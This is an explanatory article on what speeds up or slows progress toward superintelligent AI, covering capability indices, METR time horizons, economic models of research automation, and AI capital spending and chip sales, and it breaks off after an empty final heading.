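# What speeds up and slows down progress toward superintelligent AI: money, researchers, scale and engineering limits

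## What the pace of AI progress means and what feeds it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No current system meets this definition. The pace of AI progress is the rate at which the strongest systems become more capable. It depends on how much money companies invest, how many able people work on AI, how much computing power they have, and how hard it is to build and run ever larger systems. Economists, statisticians, engineers and forecasters who have studied these drivers disagree about which matters most and whether any could run out.

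Researchers track progress toward superintelligence through the abilities of existing models, because there is no superintelligent AI to measure against directly. They mostly use two scales. The research organisation Epoch AI computes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the results of many tests. METR, a non-profit, estimates a model's time horizon in minutes or hours of human work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

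A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which a model earns a score between 0 and 100%. Most benchmarks wear out within one to three years, because the best models come close to full marks and the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI gets round this by joining old benchmarks to new ones through the models that have taken both. It fits one equation to all the results together:

score = σ(a × (C − D))

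Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into one half, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half. The model's ECI is the fitted C after rescaling.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the ECI scale. GPT-4, from March 2023, has an ECI of about 126. It scored 92% on a set of school arithmetic problems and 1% on a much harder set of competition problems. GPT-5, from August 2025, has an ECI of 150 and scored 87% on the competition problems. Between the two, the odds of a correct answer on the competition set rose by roughly 30% on average for each additional ECI point. The figure would differ on a benchmark with a different slope.

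Epoch AI chose the scale arbitrarily, giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 150 to GPT-5. It warns that a single score means nothing without another to compare it with. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as large an advance as one from 140 to 150, and the scale has no maximum. The index also shares the faults of its benchmarks. For example, developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests. A single score can also hide differences in what models do well. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone.

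### The time horizon

METR begins with human work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, the organisation pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. AI models then attempt the same tasks, normally six times each, and METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

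log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A stronger model has a higher α, and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which equals 2 to the power α/β. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates GPT-4's time horizon at about 4 minutes. METR's figure for GPT-5 is 2 hours and 17 minutes.

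When the horizon doubles, a model has even odds of completing tasks that take a human twice as long. The horizon is measured in human working time, not in how long the model can work unattended, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The even odds are an average across tasks, so a model may reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

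Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore far easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains.

The time horizons for recent models are also very uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it then had. The growth rate, which matters more for studying pace, is less uncertain than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness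 check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR published its latest update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The additions include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

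No score on either scale corresponds to superintelligence. The ECI has no maximum and no level marked as human ability. The time horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, but these are competent professionals new to the project, doing self-contained tasks that a computer can grade. Superintelligence is defined by comparison with the best humans, at nearly everything. A task that no human can finish has no human completion time, so the time horizon stops working around the point where superintelligence would begin. Both measures can show that progress has sped up or slowed down, but not how far away superintelligence is.

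### From money to capability

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes AI progress as a feedback loop. It starts with money, which AI companies spend on chips, electricity and staff. The staff look for better methods of building models, testing their ideas with experiments run on the chips. The company then applies its best methods in a large training run, the computation that produces a finished model. Better methods and a bigger run both make the model more capable. Data is another input, and a shortage of good data could limit a model's capability even when chips are plentiful.

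A more capable model affects later progress in two ways. Customers pay for it and investors expect them to pay more, so the company can buy more chips and hire more people. Investors' expectations matter more than current revenue, since outside investment still covers most of what the companies spend. The model also helps with research, for instance by writing the code for the next experiments. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes this as a loop in which a higher ECI adds to the supply of research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort raises the ECI again. Any of these effects may be small. Extra labour adds little, for example, if researchers are already waiting for chips to run their experiments.

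The two loops run at different speeds. A company can use a new model in its own research within days. Turning revenue into computing power takes much longer, because someone must first build a data centre. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the build time at about two years for a site that draws a gigawatt of electricity. Lead time is the time between deciding to build computing capacity and using it.

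Computing power, or compute, appears at several points in the chain, and it matters which kind is meant:

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation.
- Experimental compute is the computing power spent on research runs that do not produce a released model.
- Inference compute is the computing power spent on running a trained model, whether for customers or for the company's own research.

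These uses compete for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% went to experiments.

Algorithmic efficiency measures progress in methods. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so it doubles when researchers find a way to reach the same level with half the compute. The training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

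Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP this year. Next year it uses five times as much, and its researchers have cut the compute needed for any given result to a third. Effective compute is then 5 × 3 = 15 times as large, which means the company would have needed 15 × 10²⁶ FLOP to get the same model with the old methods. If both rates hold for another year, effective compute reaches 225 times the original. These rates are realistic. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and a threefold yearly gain in efficiency is a common estimate, although others run as high as tenfold.

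Multiplying the two factors treats them as interchangeable, which they may not be. Some methods help only in very large training runs, so part of what looks like progress in methods would not have happened without the growth in compute.

### The measured pace

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Since then the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, one point corresponds to 26 days of progress at the frontier.

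METR's time horizon suggests a similar pace. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the horizon. Fourteen points a year would then equal 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with about 197 days over the whole record since 2019.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that benchmarks are shaped partly by the models of their day, and that a distortion common to both scales could have produced the 2024 acceleration on each. The essay compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

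Effective compute offers a rough cross-check. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure from Epoch AI's data of about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute. If better methods count as much as more compute, a fifteenfold rise in effective compute should add between 17 and 18 points. That is close to the 14 points a year of the reasoning era, but nearly three times the rate for models without reasoning. This calculation can indicate little more than an order of magnitude.

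The pace may since have risen again, at least at one company. METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check how METR reached the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

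### Limits that slow progress and limits that stop it

A shortage anywhere in the chain slows progress, but most shortages don't stop it. If training compute stopped growing while algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of fifteenfold, and the 225-fold gain in the earlier example would take about five years instead of two. Efficiency would probably grow more slowly too, since researchers have always made their discoveries while compute was growing. But a fixed number of researchers with a fixed number of chips would still run experiments and build on what they learned. If each improvement took more research effort than the last, which economists call diminishing returns, progress would keep slowing but not stop.

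A limit can stop progress altogether only if it caps the result itself. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out the arithmetic on a chip. If kernels already achieve 50% of what the chip could do, research can make them at most twice as good. Even a cap like this ends progress only if the other routes to improvement are closed too.

A cap can also arise when only some parts of the work improve. Suppose a training process has two necessary stages that each use one unit of compute. If AI researchers cut the second stage's compute tenfold, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1. If they cut it a thousandfold, the total is still just above 1. The whole process can't become twice as efficient until someone improves the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a real acceleration that fades once there is nothing left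 to gain from the easy part. During the spurt, it would be hard to tell apart from a lasting acceleration.

Some limits might only delay progress, or they might cap it. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell considers a future in which AI systems do all AI research and companies can run millions of them at once. A person or system would still have to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Trammell argues that this could delay a runaway acceleration and might cap progress.

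## Economic models of how researchers and computing power combine

Extra research labour, human or artificial, speeds up AI progress by an amount that depends on how hard the next improvement is to find and how much computing power the search needs. Economic models put both factors into equations, and economists can estimate some of the terms from past growth.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a very simple version in the book *Superintelligence* (2014):

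rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, defines optimization power as the effort applied to improving a system, and recalcitrance as how hard the system is to improve. Suppose a system does all the work of improving itself, so that effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows faster than exponentially and can, in theory, become infinite by a definite date.

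One of Bostrom's example curves does this after 18 months. As MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out, Bostrom described the equations as "intended for illustration only" and noted that physical limits would intervene. The formula also doesn't specify how recalcitrance behaves, which matters most. *Superintelligence 6* found Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance weak because it relied on stocks of unused hardware and content, which AI developers could use only once and had probably used up already. The argument for fast growth then had to rest on an enormous increase in effort.

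### The Jones model

In 1995 the economist Charles I. Jones published a growth model with measurable counterparts to both of Bostrom's terms. Applied to AI, with A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, it reads:

improvement in A per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ sets the units. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is one half, a company that quadruples its research staff only doubles its rate of discovery, because people working side by side often pursue the same ideas. The exponent β stands for diminishing returns to research. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

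growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

This has the same form as Bostrom's formula, with R^λ as the effort and A^β as the resistance. When β is above zero, a team of fixed size achieves shrinking percentage gains, so steady growth requires a growing research effort. The growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort then settles at λ/β, which economists call the return to research. They can estimate this ratio from the two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately.

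Once AI systems do all the research, research effort rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last if the return is above 1, and more time if it is below 1.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) looked for diminishing returns to research across a range of industries, products and firms. In every case, research effort was rising while research productivity fell sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Sustaining it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

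This is good evidence that β is above zero in most fields, but it doesn't show that the return to research is below 1. Chip density doubled about twenty times over the period, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, a little more than four doublings. Each doubling of the workforce therefore went with nearly five doublings of density. With a return that high, progress would have accelerated if the chips had been designing the next chips and nothing else had been in short supply.

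### Labour and compute as substitutes

The Jones model treats research effort as one number, but AI research needs both labour and experimental compute. The elasticity of substitution describes how easily one can replace the other. Economists often combine them as follows, where K is compute, L is labour and s is the elasticity of substitution:

research effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (s − 1)/s

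The halves give the two inputs equal weight. Suppose a company starts with one unit of each, and AI systems then multiply its labour while the number of chips stays the same. Research effort rises to the following multiples of its starting level:

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
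| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Perfect substitution | 5.5 | 50.5 | 500.5 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is zero, every experiment needs a fixed amount of computing, so adding researchers without more computing power does not increase research effort. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra researchers help a little by choosing and designing experiments better, but no amount of labour can more than double research effort. Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort only 32-fold.

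The elasticity therefore affects whether AI progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for acceleration. If the elasticity is above 1, the return to research must exceed 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weights, the return must exceed 2. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort, so progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of humans could already have set off an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

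Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. A company that keeps its costs down will use more computing per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing, and the size of the increase shows how easily it can substitute computing for employees. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute, which gave them 27 yearly observations.

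Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing was associated with 2.58% more research compute per employee. That makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, and replaced the quantity of compute with the number of such experiments a company could afford. The estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

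The result reverses because one version prices computing per arithmetic operation and the other per frontier-scale experiment. Operations became much cheaper relative to wages, while companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are using it to replace something else. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on an input that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they can't easily replace it.

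The data are not enough to tell which of the two versions is right. The baseline uses somewhat better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and it did. Both versions also depend on Whitfill and Wu's assumption, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute. That is far from the 90% share for experiments that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year. A wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, because the method relies on changes over time. If the true ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier-experiment estimate could be badly wrong.

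### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula for how labour and compute combine. They ask how much extra research effort a more capable model provides at present, whatever the reason. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in human researchers or computing power, if

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

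Each factor is an elasticity or the equivalent, and their product measures how large a further improvement one pass through the loop produces, relative to the initial improvement. Cunningham and colleagues take values for two of the three factors from published data and solve for the third.

They put the return to research at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research both roughly triple each year. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They also assume that each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute raises capability by 6.5 ECI points. The product of these two factors and the third, the effect of capability on research effort, then exceeds 1 if each ECI point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

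A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI by 0.065 points. If each point increases research effort by 15%, effort then grows by about 1%. With a return to research of 1, that extra effort is just enough to yield another 1% gain in efficiency. If each point adds less than 15%, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models to estimate how close the industry is to a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas a self-sustaining loop would need 15% per point, or more than a ninefold gain. The fourfold figure is probably too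 high, and time saved on engineering tasks tends to overstate the gain in research output, which also depends on computing power. On these numbers, each improvement leads to at most about 0.6 times as much further improvement, so the loop does not sustain itself.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the highest estimate in the range, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

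Another method used by Cunningham and colleagues suggests a higher bar. It treats the AI workforce as the number of copies running, multiplied by a quality factor that rises with capability. Older estimates of how far a better model can replace extra inference compute imply that one ECI point is equivalent to having 15 to 30% more copies. Those extra copies help only to the extent that research depends on AI labour, which they measure by the share of its research budget a company spends on running models. That share would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold. Companies don't publish the figure, and Cunningham and colleagues assume it is still low, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

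The test also distinguishes acceleration from full automation, which people often conflate. In these models, a fully automated research programme can still slow down if finding new ideas gets harder fast enough, and acceleration can begin while humans still do part of the work. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

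Even a strong loop might improve only some abilities, because it only needs models that are good at finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow skills are more likely than broad capabilities to accelerate in the near term, because AI systems improve fastest at work that a computer can check. Superintelligence, as defined here, would require broad capabilities to accelerate.

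### The loop through revenue

All these calculations hold computing power fixed, so they leave out the revenue from better models that can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model in two parts. In one, revenue pays for training compute and data, which raise capability directly. In the other, it pays for the experimental and inference compute that researchers use to find better methods. The strengths of the loops add up, so revenue can make progress accelerate when the research loop alone is too weak. The first part could cause acceleration even without better algorithms.

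Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loop out of their calibration because it is slower, but their figures allow a rough estimate of its strength. They cite growth of about threefold a year in AI companies' revenue. At 14 ECI points a year, each point corresponds to about 8% more revenue. Multiplying by 6.5 points gives the direct loop through training compute a strength of about 0.5, compared with about 0.6 for the research loop. Their combined strength just reaches 1, which neither loop reaches alone. The 8% and 0.5 figures are probably too high, since revenue also grows when more customers discover existing models. Still, a limit that rules out acceleration on a fixed stock of chips might not rule it out if the industry keeps buying more.

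*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole economy. Its model has several research sectors that feed into each other, and an economy whose output pays for further research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this as long as automation spread fast enough.

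A model that gives an infinite result has left out whatever would stop growth in practice. In the economic loop, one such limit may be the size of the economy. AI companies can triple their spending for years while it is a small share of world output, but after that, spending can grow no faster than output. Acceleration would then require AI to make the whole economy grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues found little evidence that AI has had a measurable effect on economic growth so far.

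### The case for acceleration on fixed hardware

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic about the research loop alone. Their Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), considers what happens once AI systems can do every task in AI research, assuming that the amount of computing hardware stops growing at that point.

One illustration uses automated researchers who each write one paper a month. At first the chips can run only one researcher. After two papers, a researcher needs half as much computing power, so the same chips can run two. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers then available need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. If instead each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last,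 the second takes three papers and a month and a half, and the third takes a little over a month. The intervals keep shrinking, and in the model the number of researchers becomes infinite after eight months. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, a threshold that corresponds to a return to research of 1.

To estimate the real return, Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which compared gains in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. It gave a central value of 1.4 and a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Figures for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because training efficiency doesn't reflect techniques applied after training or abilities that earlier models lacked.

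Eth and Davidson then halved their estimate, to between 0.5 and 2, because past software gains came while computing power was growing. More chips allowed more experiments, and each jump in scale opened up a new set of easy discoveries. Neither would continue on fixed hardware. They conclude that a software-only explosion is "at least decently likely" but that nobody can be confident either way. The size of their adjustments is a matter of judgment, and the adjustments are large enough to move the estimate across the threshold for such an explosion.

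Another obstacle is that a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay acceleration more than prevent it. Developers could use a 30-fold gain in efficiency partly to train a larger model and partly to cut the training run to a third of its length, and later gains could shorten the runs further.

Progress could also be fast with a return below 1. If software first doubled a month after AI systems became able to do all AI research, and the return were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year, a gain Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the current yearly gain from software and hardware combined.

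### More tasks and cheaper labour

In the usual version of the Jones model, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students could match a leading AI researcher. Tadepalli's own model, published in October, divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can do some of these tasks, and only humans can do the rest.

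AI progress then increases both the share of tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. Progress accelerates only if both increase fast enough. If AI does more work per unit of compute but takes on few new tasks, the work that only humans can do limits the overall pace. If AI takes on more tasks without doing more work per unit of compute, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

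Tadepalli measures the second effect, inference efficiency, by how fast the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls. Pooling four published estimates gives a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the return is 1.07, barely above the dividing line.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from METR's time horizon. The human completion times in METR's test suite suggest that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do roughly 60% of the remaining work. A little under half of the horizon's growth comes from better software, and counting only that part, the return on the task-automation side is 3.45. Automation of new tasks therefore looks fast enough, and the cost of running AI is the more likely constraint.

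Both figures are very uncertain. Tadepalli sampled 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in the published evidence, and modeled progress accelerated in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are weak and describe past AI development. Growth in inference efficiency accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all other inputs together. Progress accelerated in none of the combinations from the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those from the fastest fifth.

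### Assumptions that divide the models

Much of the difference between Forethought's conclusion and that of Cunningham and colleagues arises because they consider different stages of automation. Their estimates of the return to research overlap: Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 1 is at the bottom of Forethought's first range and inside its second. But once AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research workforce. The last two factors in Cunningham and colleagues' test then multiply to 1, compared with about 0.6 for today's partly automated research. Progress could therefore accelerate later despite the present shortfall, if automation continues and nothing else runs short.

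Experimental compute is the input most likely to run short, and the models treat it very differently. Tadepalli's model omits it, so the 49% applies only if experiments never hold up research. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms would make experiments require less compute, so fixed hardware could run more of them. This works if small experiments are informative, but not if researchers must test ideas at the scale of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu point out that companies use the same algorithmic gains to make those models more powerful, so the number of frontier-scale experiments stays the same.

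Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind does not change the outcome, because it multiplies the number of experiments only once. To change it, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

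A related uncertainty is whether algorithms can keep improving if training compute stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if the training run is large enough to use it. Capability would then stop rising soon after compute did, however good the researchers were. They also suggest that the past may be misleading, because companies that expect to have more chips every year have little incentive to look for methods that suit small runs. Those companies might find such methods if they had to.

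The estimates disagree partly because they measure research input differently. Tadepalli counts only staff, while Cunningham and colleagues also count computing power and estimate that research input triples each year. Using their figure in Tadepalli's calculation lowers the return on inference efficiency from 1.07 to 0.84, which is too low for acceleration.

Even a precise estimate of the returns to research might not apply to an automated workforce. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional test, which predicts an explosion if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. The historical data come from companies that doubled or tripled their staff each year. No research workforce in the data grew a thousandfold at once, so the data can't show how much the coordination problem Trammell raises would slow progress.

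Experiments inside AI companies could narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would move with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

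## Records of investment and the computing power it buys

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of the computing power they use from companies like these. Money that a customer pays Anthropic can go to Amazon for computing and then to a chipmaker, so adding up the records of revenue, capital spending and chip sales would count it more than once.

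### Capital spending, chip sales and revenue

Capital spending, or capex, pays for things that last for years, such as buildings and servers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had more than $210 billion of capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% above the same quarter of 2025, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The four companies expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Forecasters have been slow to anticipate this growth, and Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capex in 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

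Capex overstates spending on AI in some ways. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the quarter, $27.6 billion went to parts of the company outside its cloud division. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), some capex also pays for power contracts, leases on future sites and the upkeep of existing systems. But the four-company total excludes Oracle, specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and data centres that outside investors build for a tenant. Meta, for example, is funding only 20% of the $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029.

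Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and 93% of it came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion. Sales to smaller AI clouds and other businesses nearly tripled to $47.5 billion, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports. Nvidia's sales don't include the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Nvidia also keeps about three quarters of its revenue after direct costs, so a change in its prices could change its revenue even if it sold the same number of chips.

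Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts sales by the main chip designers into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. It compares chips by their rated peak speed, which real workloads may not reach, and counts them on delivery, before they are installed. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

Revenue has grown even faster than capex. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Growth may have slowed during 2026, since the total nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. The two companies count revenue differently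 when a customer uses a model through a cloud platform. Anthropic counts the full price, while OpenAI counts only its share, which was 20% before 2026 according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

Anthropic also raised $65 billion from investors in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion, and some of their money is likely to return to them as payment for computing. The cloud companies need outside money too. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had raised $255 billion in debt and new shares by June, more than twice their total for all of 2025.

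### How money becomes computing power

A typical data centre that draws one gigawatt costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Because almost all the money is due before a site starts running, companies could probably still afford to run their existing sites if investors stopped paying for new ones. Epoch AI puts the cost of the Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, at $35 billion and its capacity at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or about $50,000 for each.

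A dollar buys more computing power as chips improve. Epoch AI measured this across 24 kinds of AI chip by dividing the total computing performance sold each quarter by what buyers paid. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

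The cost of training the largest models has meanwhile grown about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If companies spend 3.5 times as much each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, training compute should grow by

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2 times a year,

which is close to the observed fivefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending supplies about three quarters of the increase and better chips supply one quarter.

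The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because few companies publish the cost of a training run. Researchers usually estimate it from the computing power used and the price of hardware, so the figures are bound to agree to some extent. An older estimate from Epoch AI had training costs growing only 2.4-fold a year, which would mean compute grew 3.6-fold a year at the same rate of chip improvement.

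Chip prices also differ from the rents that AI developers pay. Rents used to fall by around 30% a year. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, they rose by about 30% in four months in early 2026. Developers that had to rent at the new prices got less computing per dollar, even though the chips had improved.

### Training runs grow faster than the supply of chips

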